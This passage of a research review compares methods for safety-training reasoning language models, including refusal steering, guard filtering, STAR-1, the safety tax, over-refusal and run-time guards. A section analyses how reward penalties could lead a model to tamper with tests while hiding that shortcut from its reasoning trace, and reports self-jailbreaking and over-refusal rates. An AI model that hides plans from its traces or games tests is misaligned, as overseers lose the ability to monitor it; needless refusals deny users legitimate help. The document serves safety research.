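| R1-8B | 52.33 → 27.08 | 53.99 → 26.52 | 49.70 → 21.15 |

Every rate fell with ThinkSafe. It takes its prompts from SafeChain, so comparing the two helps isolate the effect of the responses. On HarmBench, ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-4B's rate from 38.21% to 9.63%, while training on SafeChain's own responses raised it to 43.69%. Training Qwen3-8B on its own filtered responses without steering also brought no benefit.

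The R1 models improved less, and R1-7B still complied with more than 40% of StrongReject's requests. Perhaps the instruction had less caution to bring out in these models. Lee and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights, which may not have been enough to change the models much.

### What the filter adds to steering

An instruction to refuse doesn't always produce a refusal. Llama Guard 3 rejected 12.86% of R1-1.5B's steered responses to harmful prompts, and training on those would have taught the student to comply. Suppose the guard catches 85% of harmful responses and wrongly rejects 3% of safe ones, as in the earlier invented example. A 12.86% rejection rate would then mean that about 12% of the steered responses were harmful, and filtering would have cut that share to about 2%. If the model instead gave harmful answers 80% of the time, the same guard would leave a dataset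 that was about 38% harmful. The filter's mistakes do less damage with steering because there are far fewer harmful responses to miss.

The guard removed almost nothing from the larger Qwen3 models' data, and a comparison on the smallest Qwen3 model also points to steering as the main cause of the gain. Lee and colleagues trained that model without a guard. The model responded to prompts without the refusal instruction, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that had the instruction in its prompt. Its safety average, where lower is safer, fell from 48.2% to 28.9%, compared with 29.65% for ThinkSafe. The model therefore became safer without a guard, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

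On the same small model, Lee and colleagues tried instructions to evaluate the risks of a prompt before refusing, or to examine its harmful intent. Both gave worse safety results than the plain instruction. They suggest that the extra steps distract the model from refusing. A larger model might do better, but the result is evidence against the idea that more reasoning about harm always makes better training data.

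A cue to think about safety isn't enough by itself, though. SafePath trains a model to begin its trace with a fixed sentence about thinking of safety first, and leaves the rest of the trace alone. When Lee and colleagues gave SafePath the same prompts as ThinkSafe, it lowered Qwen3-8B's safety average (lower is safer) from 19.57% to 11.50%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.50%. Examples of complete reasoning and refusals seem to teach the model something that the opening sentence doesn't.

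### Deliberative alignment and STAR-1

Unlike refusal steering, which gives the model a verdict, deliberative alignment teaches it rules to apply. OpenAI researchers introduced the method in December 2024. It trains the model to recall the rules without seeing them in the prompt. A developer could instead put the full safety policy into every prompt, but this would make each response slower and more expensive, and the model might overlook the relevant rule.

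Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Label each training prompt with a safety category and find the policy for that category.
2. Give a reasoning model the prompt and the policy together, and have it write a trace and an answer.
3. Delete the policy text, leaving the prompt, trace and answer.
4. Score the examples with a judge and drop the poor ones.
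5. Fine-tune the student on the rest, often followed by reinforcement learning.

In OpenAI's version, the model that generates the data can also be the one trained on it. Other groups have used a strong reasoning model to train weaker ones.

STAR-1 is a small public dataset made along these lines. Wang, Tu and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy, with an objective and rules for responding, for each of eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and misinformation. GPT-4o assigned the instructions to categories, and DeepSeek's R1, with the relevant policy in its prompt, wrote a trace and an answer for each instruction. R1's trace for the banking email includes the name of the privacy policy, the rule that the request breaks and a decision to refuse.

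GPT-4o then scored each example from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- **Safety compliance.** Both the trace and the answer should be helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Policy relevance.** The trace should apply the rules that fit the request and no others.
- **Reasoning accuracy.** The trace should be logical and should agree with the answer.

The researchers kept only the 2,368 examples (about 6%) that received full marks on all three criteria, then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained. Unlike an ordinary guard model, this judge can reject a refusal whose reasoning trace is confused.

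To test the value of the scoring, Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 lower-scoring examples, and on SafeChain. The table gives the average harmful compliance rate (%) over four benchmarks, converted from their safety rates.

| Training data | R1-1.5B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.6 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 33.9 | 32.9 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 28.7 | 29.4 |
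| Policy-based, 1,000 with lower scores | 24.0 | 16.1 |
| Policy-based, 1,000 with top scores (STAR-1) | 9.7 | 6.7 |

The last two rows are good evidence that selection can help a lot when the judge evaluates the quality of the reasoning and has well-reasoned examples to choose from. The gap between SafeChain and the lower-scoring examples is harder to interpret. Policy text in the prompt probably explains part of it, but STAR-1 also has a stronger teacher and contains only harmful prompts, while about half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless.

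Training R1-7B on the same 1,000 STAR-1 examples cut its harmful compliance rate on StrongReject from 63.9% to 1.0% in Wang, Tu and colleagues' tests, but only from 63.58% to 47.92% in Lee and colleagues' tests. The starting rates are nearly identical and both groups used a version of Llama Guard as judge, so the results most likely differ because Wang, Tu and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, while Lee and colleagues used lighter training. Comparisons between ThinkSafe and STAR-1 under the lighter training may therefore be unfair to STAR-1, although full training might also improve ThinkSafe's results on the R1 models.

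### Do the traces matter?

To test whether the reasoning itself helps, both groups removed it and kept the refusals. Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's responses to harmful prompts but kept them for harmless prompts. The table shows the safety average in percent, where lower is better.

| Student | Before training | Full traces | No traces in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
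| R1-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| R1-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 |

For R1-7B, removing the traces eliminated the whole improvement. The smallest Qwen3 model did slightly better without them. Lee and colleagues' appendix describes removing them as consistently harmful for the Qwen3 models, which doesn't fit that result, so the evidence for this family is unclear.

A worse average doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers, because it also counts refusals of harmless prompts. DirectRefusal, which trains on refusals with a fixed trace, nearly halved R1-7B's harmful compliance on StrongReject, but a rise in needless refusals cancelled out the gain and left the model with an average of 44.9%. The same may have happened when Lee and colleagues removed the traces. Their variant also required a model to think before some answers but not others, and they suggest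 that this switching may disrupt its reasoning in general.

The test on STAR-1 avoids the first problem because it measured only harmful compliance. Wang, Tu and colleagues also included ordinary chat models, which answer without writing a trace. The figures are again averages over four benchmarks, converted to harmful compliance rates in percent.

| Model | Before training | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without traces |
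|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 64.2 | 9.7 | 45.9 |
| R1-7B | 54.6 | 6.7 | 20.8 |
| R1-8B | 44.3 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (chat) | 18.4 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | 19.3 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 15.0 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The traces helped all three reasoning models, and the smallest one most. Refusals without traces still helped the other two a lot, so a large part of STAR-1's benefit comes from the clear refusals themselves. The chat models did better without the traces. Safety training seems to work best when its examples have the same form as the model's usual responses. This is a simpler explanation than the model learning to deliberate about harm.

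Learning the reasons for a refusal may also help a model refuse in new situations. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, point out that a model can learn to answer "I'm sorry" from superficial features of a request. They trained a Llama model on plain refusals and found that its activations clearly separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreak prompts of kinds absent from the training data were mixed in with the harmless ones. Their method generates responses with guidelines about intent, context and ethics in the prompt, keeps those whose reasoning follows the guidelines and ends in a refusal, and trains on them without the guidelines. They report that it generalises better to unfamiliar attacks.

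They also argue that the refusal-trained model already had the knowledge to resist those attacks. When they sampled up to 128 responses per prompt and counted an attack as a failure if any response was safe, average attack success fell by 60%. This test is very lenient, because a model that refused 5% of attempts at random would have a 99.9% chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries. The result shows that the model can produce safe responses for a developer to find, but it is weak evidence that the model understands the attacks.

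### How few examples are enough?

Yong and Bach found that a model may need very little of this data if training includes it early enough. They added about 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science problems and puzzles used to train s1.1-7B, the model that outlined how to steal credit card details. They repeated the training from the original Qwen model, and the new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

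The original Qwen model also complied with fewer than 5% of StrongReject's requests, so the 50 examples preserved caution that the model already had. Restoring caution after a model has lost it may take more examples. Yong and Bach did not run the same test with 50 plain refusals or 50 guard-approved responses from SafeChain, so the experiment shows that a little safety data is enough, but not that the reasoning in that data made the difference.

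The new model's reasoning also seems to have changed less than its behaviour, since about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. Its compliance score had fallen, so the examples may have worked mainly by making it less willing to comply, with better reasoning explaining at most part of the effect.

### Unsafe behaviour that survives

Some of the old behaviour also remains after larger amounts of policy-based training. In a study published in April 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang used seven reasoning models as teachers and six ordinary chat models as students. They used the 41,000 prompts that STAR-1 was drawn from and filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer, so choosing the safest available teacher does not guarantee the safest student.

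Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight responses to each harmful test prompt. In many cases where a student's single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses often still contained the new style of reasoning. The students had learned to deliberate but sometimes complied afterward.

To find out where the unsafe responses came from, the researchers compared each student with its own original version. They ran both on the same prompt and response and measured the similarity between their activations at the last token:

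$$\text{similarity}=\frac{h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe responses than for safe ones. The two versions' token probabilities were also closer on unsafe responses. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and that the training has not fully replaced it.

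The measurement fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The students trained on refusals with policy reasoning, so one would expect the two versions to differ most on refusals, whatever causes the remaining failures. The measurement can still be used to choose safer responses. When the researchers generated eight responses and kept the one least similar to the original model, attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, compared with almost no change when they picked one at random. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the method still reduced attack success by 22% to 48%.

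Because of this persistence, good examples may not replace bad habits. A student can learn a new way of reasoning about harmful requests and still use the old one, though less often.

### Can training on reasoning make it less revealing?

The most serious objection to shaping a model's reasoning is that the model may learn to write acceptable traces without changing its behavior. Traces are useful to developers partly because they can reveal a bad plan, and training that makes every trace look good could make them useless for this purpose.

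The danger is clearest in reinforcement learning with a penalty on what the model writes in its trace. Suppose a model can either solve a coding task properly or take a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests. The shortcut earns reward *R*, proper work earns a smaller reward *r*, and a penalty *c* applies whenever the trace mentions a shortcut. The model's options are then worth:

- *R* − *c* for taking the shortcut and mentioning it
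- *r* for doing the work properly
- *R* for taking the shortcut without mentioning it

Saying nothing gets the highest reward, however large the penalty. Reinforcement learning is good at finding responses like this because the model generates many responses and training favours those that score highest.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples such as STAR-1's instead raises the probability of a particular trace together with the refusal that follows it. The student doesn't try out alternatives during training, and training doesn't reward it for leaving a bad plan out of its trace. Yong and Bach's result is mildly reassuring because self-jailbreaking remained visible in the traces after the supervised safety training. A penalty on self-jailbreaking sentences might have removed them without removing the tendency behind them.

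The distinction is less sharp when a guard filters a model's own traces. The first training update in self-distillation moves the model towards whatever the guard accepts, much as reinforcement learning would with a reward of 1 for each accepted response. If the guard reads the trace, a response that hides bad intent passes more easily than one that states it. One round of filtering on a fixed dataset probably creates little pressure to hide bad intent, but repeatedly sampling, filtering and retraining would create much more.

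Lee and colleagues came closer to the danger in their reinforcement learning run, where the reward was Llama Guard's confidence that the trace and answer were safe. They do not report checking whether the traces became less informative. A developer can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the answer, although training on the answer may still affect the trace because the same weights produce both.

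A misleading trace would do limited damage to evaluation when a request is plainly harmful, because a judge can read the harmful answer itself. It would matter more when the answer looks harmless and only the trace shows the problem, as when an agent takes a hidden shortcut in a long task. A developer who trains on safety reasoning can check for misleading traces by scoring answers separately from traces and by testing whether the bad plans a model acts on still appear in its traces.

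## What do the alternatives cost, and is the classifier better used elsewhere?

Training that shapes a model's reasoning can lower harmful compliance much further than filtering alone, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests or reason less well. Developers can also use the classifier to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, or to block harmful responses from a deployed model. In published experiments, both uses cut harmful output by more than filtering a model's own responses did, though each has drawbacks.

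### The safety tax

Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability after safety training the safety tax. The term comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), which describes an experiment in two stages. Training a model to reason weakened its safety, and safety training afterwards restored the safety but weakened the reasoning. If $J$ is a model's score on reasoning tests, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its weights before and after safety training, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop

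$$J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)$$

when this is positive, and as zero otherwise.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the loss as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall. Lee and colleagues' results support the second view. They averaged each model's accuracy over three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table shows how many percentage points that average changed after each of four kinds of safety training.

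| Student | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −4.33 | −5.09 | −3.26 | −0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.89 | −3.94 | +0.15 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.18 | −0.54 | +0.15 | +2.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.90 | +2.60 | +2.51 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.79 | −3.50 | n/a | −0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.32 | −2.87 | n/a | +0.16 |
| R1-1.5B | −0.90 | −0.23 | −1.57 | +3.53 |
| R1-7B | −1.54 | +0.12 | −0.99 | +0.43 |
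| R1-8B | −4.74 | −3.61 | −3.17 | −0.11 |

ThinkSafe never lowered a model's score by more than one point, while SafeChain lowered the scores of five of the nine models by about three points or more. Some gains are less impressive than they look. Qwen3-8B improved under every method, mostly because its GPQA score rose from 50.69% to between 57% and 60%. Before training, it had scored lower on GPQA than the 4-billion-parameter model, so the 50.69% was probably too low. Without GPQA, ThinkSafe's gain on Qwen3-8B is only 0.1 points. For R1-1.5B, most of the gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

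### Why a teacher's responses may fit badly

One explanation for the tax is that a teacher's safe responses are unlike anything the student would write. Of all the targets a guard would accept, the student's own filtered distribution, $p^{+}$, is the closest to the original student. If a developer uses a teacher's filtered distribution, $p_T^{+}$, instead, the distance grows by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T^{+}\,\|\,p^{+})$$

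This extra term includes differences that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a teacher and a student would refuse a request for the same reason, but the teacher starts its traces with "Okay, so" and the student starts with "First". Training on the teacher's traces makes the student more likely to start with "Okay, so". This doesn't make the student safer, but it changes weights that the student also uses to do maths.

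Refusal steering also moves the target away from $p^{+}$, but only on harmful prompts. Let $\lambda$ be the share of prompts that are harmful. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the teacher's average extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and let *H* be the extra divergence that steering causes. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe's target is closer to the original student than the teacher's target whenever

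$$(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda G_h>\lambda H$$

These divergences are hard to measure directly, so the researchers measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gives each token. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 65% and 14%. Part of the gap probably arises because Lee and colleagues sampled ThinkSafe's responses at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens.

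Training on unfamiliar text does not always damage reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher on reasoning after training on STAR-1 (65.02%) than after ThinkSafe (64.39%), even though STAR-1's text had higher perplexity for the model. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, which may be too little unfamiliar text to harm reasoning.

Training on more data from a badly matched teacher did far more damage. When Lee and colleagues swapped steered data between Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points, to about 42%. R1-1.5B is a weaker reasoner, but its own average was 53.77%, so copying a weaker model can't explain the whole drop. Qwen3-8B also reasoned worse after training on R1-7B's data.

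Self-generated text can also be a poor fit if its format is wrong. When Lee and colleagues removed the traces from Qwen3-4B's own refusals, the model's reasoning average after training was 57.8% instead of 77.2%. That gap is larger than any loss in the table above, even though no other model wrote any of the data.

### Rewriting the data to suit the student

If the mismatch causes the safety tax, rewriting a teacher's responses in the student's own words should reduce it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Yong and Bach had observed self-jailbreaking in this model, among others.

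1. Show the student each trace from an existing safety dataset and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words. Do the same for each answer.
2. Reject any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task.
3. Use the original text wherever a rewrite fails.
4. Fine-tune the student on the result.

They applied this to DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Each trace in the R1-ACT dataset follows three fixed steps: understanding the problem, assessing the harm and planning the response. The table shows average reasoning accuracy and the average share of safe responses to harmful prompts, in percent. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

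| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe, original data | Safe, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning with little loss of average safety, but all three models still reasoned worse than before safety training. Safety fell more on some tests. With DirectRefusal, rewriting the data lowered the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%. On the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, ordinary safety training cut the reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%. Rewriting raised it to 60.1% but lowered the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%.

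These losses are far larger than the ones Lee and colleagues measured. Xie and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, with a learning rate five times as high. In the reasoning tests, they also allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, while Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768. Some of the measured loss may come from traces that reached the token limit before finishing.

Two further experiments link the loss to the amount of unfamiliar text. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then kept the total at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include 600 examples with no rewriting, yet accuracy in that condition was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. Single training runs evidently vary a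 lot, but the overall change in accuracy within each experiment is much larger than that difference.

Repetition may be part of the explanation. Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, whose traces follow fixed patterns, and raised reasoning scores by only 3.4 points with STAR-1, whose traces vary. Student models may lose reasoning ability by training on the same short pattern hundreds of times. Rewriting would break up that pattern as well as make the text more familiar to the student.

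Training fewer weights may avoid the loss in reasoning performance altogether. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score. The matching run with the original data left all three safety scores exactly unchanged. That run probably failed to train the model at all, so we can't use it to tell how much the rewriting contributed.

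### Refusing harmless requests

A developer can lower harmful compliance simply by making a model refuse more often. The table shows results in percent for the smallest Qwen3 model. Harmful compliance is the average over HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak.

| Training for Qwen3-0.6B | Harmful compliance | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 44.95 |
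| DirectRefusal | 30.7 | 83.6 | 40.62 |
| SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.86 |
| STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.69 |
| ThinkSafe | 37.4 | 6.4 | 43.97 |

DirectRefusal gave the lowest harmful compliance but by far the most needless refusals. With ThinkSafe, the model refused 16 of the 250 harmless prompts, only three more than before training. This difference can be hard to see in the safety average because over-refusal makes up only a quarter of it. A model that refused every request would score 25%, better than ThinkSafe's 29.65% on this model.

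Harmless prompts in the training data probably help prevent over-refusal. SafeChain and ThinkSafe include them, while DirectRefusal and STAR-1 train only on harmful ones. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with R1-ACT, which includes both kinds. Training s1.1-7B on just ten examples, all of them harmful, raised its share of safe responses from 38.3% to 88.4%, but the model then refused 56.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. After training on all 959 examples, it refused 18.8%.

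The strength of the training also matters. After training on STAR-1, Lee and colleagues' seven models refused between 1.2% and 22.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When Xie and colleagues updated all the weights, the refusal rate was 50.8%.

Over-refusal can also increase in later stages of training. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes safety training for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and tests the model on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts lowered the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages, which included training on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered it to 15.3 but raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 12.5%. Accuracy on GPQA did not fall. Scale AI sells training data and ran the evaluation itself, but it did report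 the increase in over-refusal.

### The guard as a reward

When Lee and colleagues used the guard as a reward, they trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. If response *i* gets reward $r_i$, training raises or lowers its probability according to

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the responses to the same prompt. The student must keep writing new responses throughout training, which makes the method slow.

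The researchers compared GRPO with ThinkSafe and with online self-distillation, their guard-free method that trains the student to match a frozen, steered copy of itself. All runs started from Qwen3-0.6B and used the same hardware. A lower safety average is better.

| Method | Safety average (%) | Reasoning (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.22 | 44.95 | n/a |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
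| Online self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with matching | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |

ThinkSafe's time includes 0.45 hours to generate the data. The version with matching differs only in its training on harmless prompts, where the student learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token. This adds 24 minutes and nearly closes the reasoning gap with the online methods.

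GRPO had no refusal instruction, while the other methods did. That may explain its weaker safety result better than any general disadvantage of reinforcement learning.

In a larger test, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on, using 13,700 harmful prompts. They had first dropped every prompt whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the training relies on differences between responses to the same prompt. One version of the reward was 1 if their Qwen3Guard model labelled both the trace and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

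The other version, a hybrid reward, used a second model's helpfulness score. It capped the score at −10 for an unsafe trace or answer and at −5 for a refusal, so the best strategy was to respond safely while still offering the user some help. Two other models judged safety in the final test, so the same guard was not used for both training and evaluation.

| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on (%) | Before | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
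|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe, judged by WildGuard | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard (general helpfulness) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

Training with the guard-only reward made the model refuse 95.2% of test prompts. The Qwen team does not specify whether this rate covers only the 210 harmless prompts or also the 2,000 harmful ones. If it covers both, most of the refusals would be proper responses to harmful requests, and the over-refusal rate could be much lower.

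The hybrid reward is more useful, but it lowers the GPQA score by 4.7 points. Its safety is also less certain, because Qwen3-235B rated 16.6% of the responses unsafe and WildGuard only 2.6%. Even by Qwen3-235B's ratings, the share of unsafe responses fell from 56.2% to 16.6%, a much clearer benefit than Lee and colleagues saw when they filtered Qwen3-8B's own unsteered responses.

Reinforcement learning can also damage the trace when the reward depends only on the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, trained a cybersecurity model for Cisco on tasks with checkable answers. At first, the model learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless traces, some of which contained only the word "No". The researchers fixed this by penalising missing, very short or repetitive traces. A developer who shows the guard only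 the answer, to keep traces honest, may need a similar penalty.

### The guard as a run-time block

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and run the guard on live traffic, returning a refusal message whenever the guard flags a prompt or response. Yang and colleagues tested this on HarmBench's 400 text prompts, using their finished model, which had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning.

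- Without a system prompt, the model handled 54.25% of the prompts safely.
- With a system prompt that included safety instructions, it handled 93.00% safely.
- With the same system prompt and Llama Guard 3 checking inputs and outputs, the figure was 98.25%.

The system prompt reduced the number of failures from 183 to 28, and adding the guard reduced it to 7. The guard stopped three quarters of the remaining failures, with no training and no effect on the model's reasoning ability. Yang and colleagues did not test the guard without the system prompt, so its effect on the original 183 failures is unknown.

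They also don't report how many harmless requests the guard blocked, which matters for a model whose users routinely ask about malware and security flaws. A false alarm at run time denies a user an answer, whereas one during filtering only removes a training example. Suppose a service sends 10,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful, and the guard has the 85% catch rate and 3% false-alarm rate from the earlier invented example. It would block about 43 harmful responses and 299 harmless ones, so about seven in eight blocked responses would be harmless.

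HarmBench is also an easy test for the guard. The Qwen team measured an F1 score of 99.0% for Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench's prompts, but only 53.8% on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot. A block that works nearly perfectly on HarmBench could make many more mistakes on ordinary traffic.

Waiting for a guard to check the complete response delays its delivery, but checking after delivery may be too late. The Qwen team built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels each token as the model writes it. To limit false alarms, it flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Its F1 scores average about two points lower than those of the version that reads the whole response. On the team's test of responses from reasoning models, the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard scored 85.4%, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 3.

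ReasoningGuard, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, is a gentler run-time method that redirects the model's reasoning instead of blocking its answer. It inserts a reminder into the trace to consider whether to answer at all, then samples several continuations and keeps the one that attends most to the reminder. On R1-8B this added about 9% to generation time. Placing the reminder at the very start of the trace lowered XSTest scores to between 0.37 and 0.56, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 when it came just after the model had restated the request. The researchers attribute the lower scores to excessive caution.

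All of these run-time methods protect users only while they are switched on. They don't change the weights, so Cisco's model is just as likely to comply with a harmful request that gets past Llama Guard as it is without the guard. A company that runs a model on its own servers can make every request pass through the guard, but Cisco released its model publicly, so anyone can download it and run it without the guard or the system prompt. In that form, the model handled 54.25% of HarmBench's prompts safely.

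Even users with good intentions may run a model without a guard. Scale AI gives the example of a defence agency analyst who runs an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection, and therefore without a provider's filter. The model itself then has to distinguish a request to summarise a chemical plant accident from a request for help causing one. Unlike a provider's filter, safety training is part of the model's weights, although a determined user can remove it with a small amount of harmful fine-tuning.
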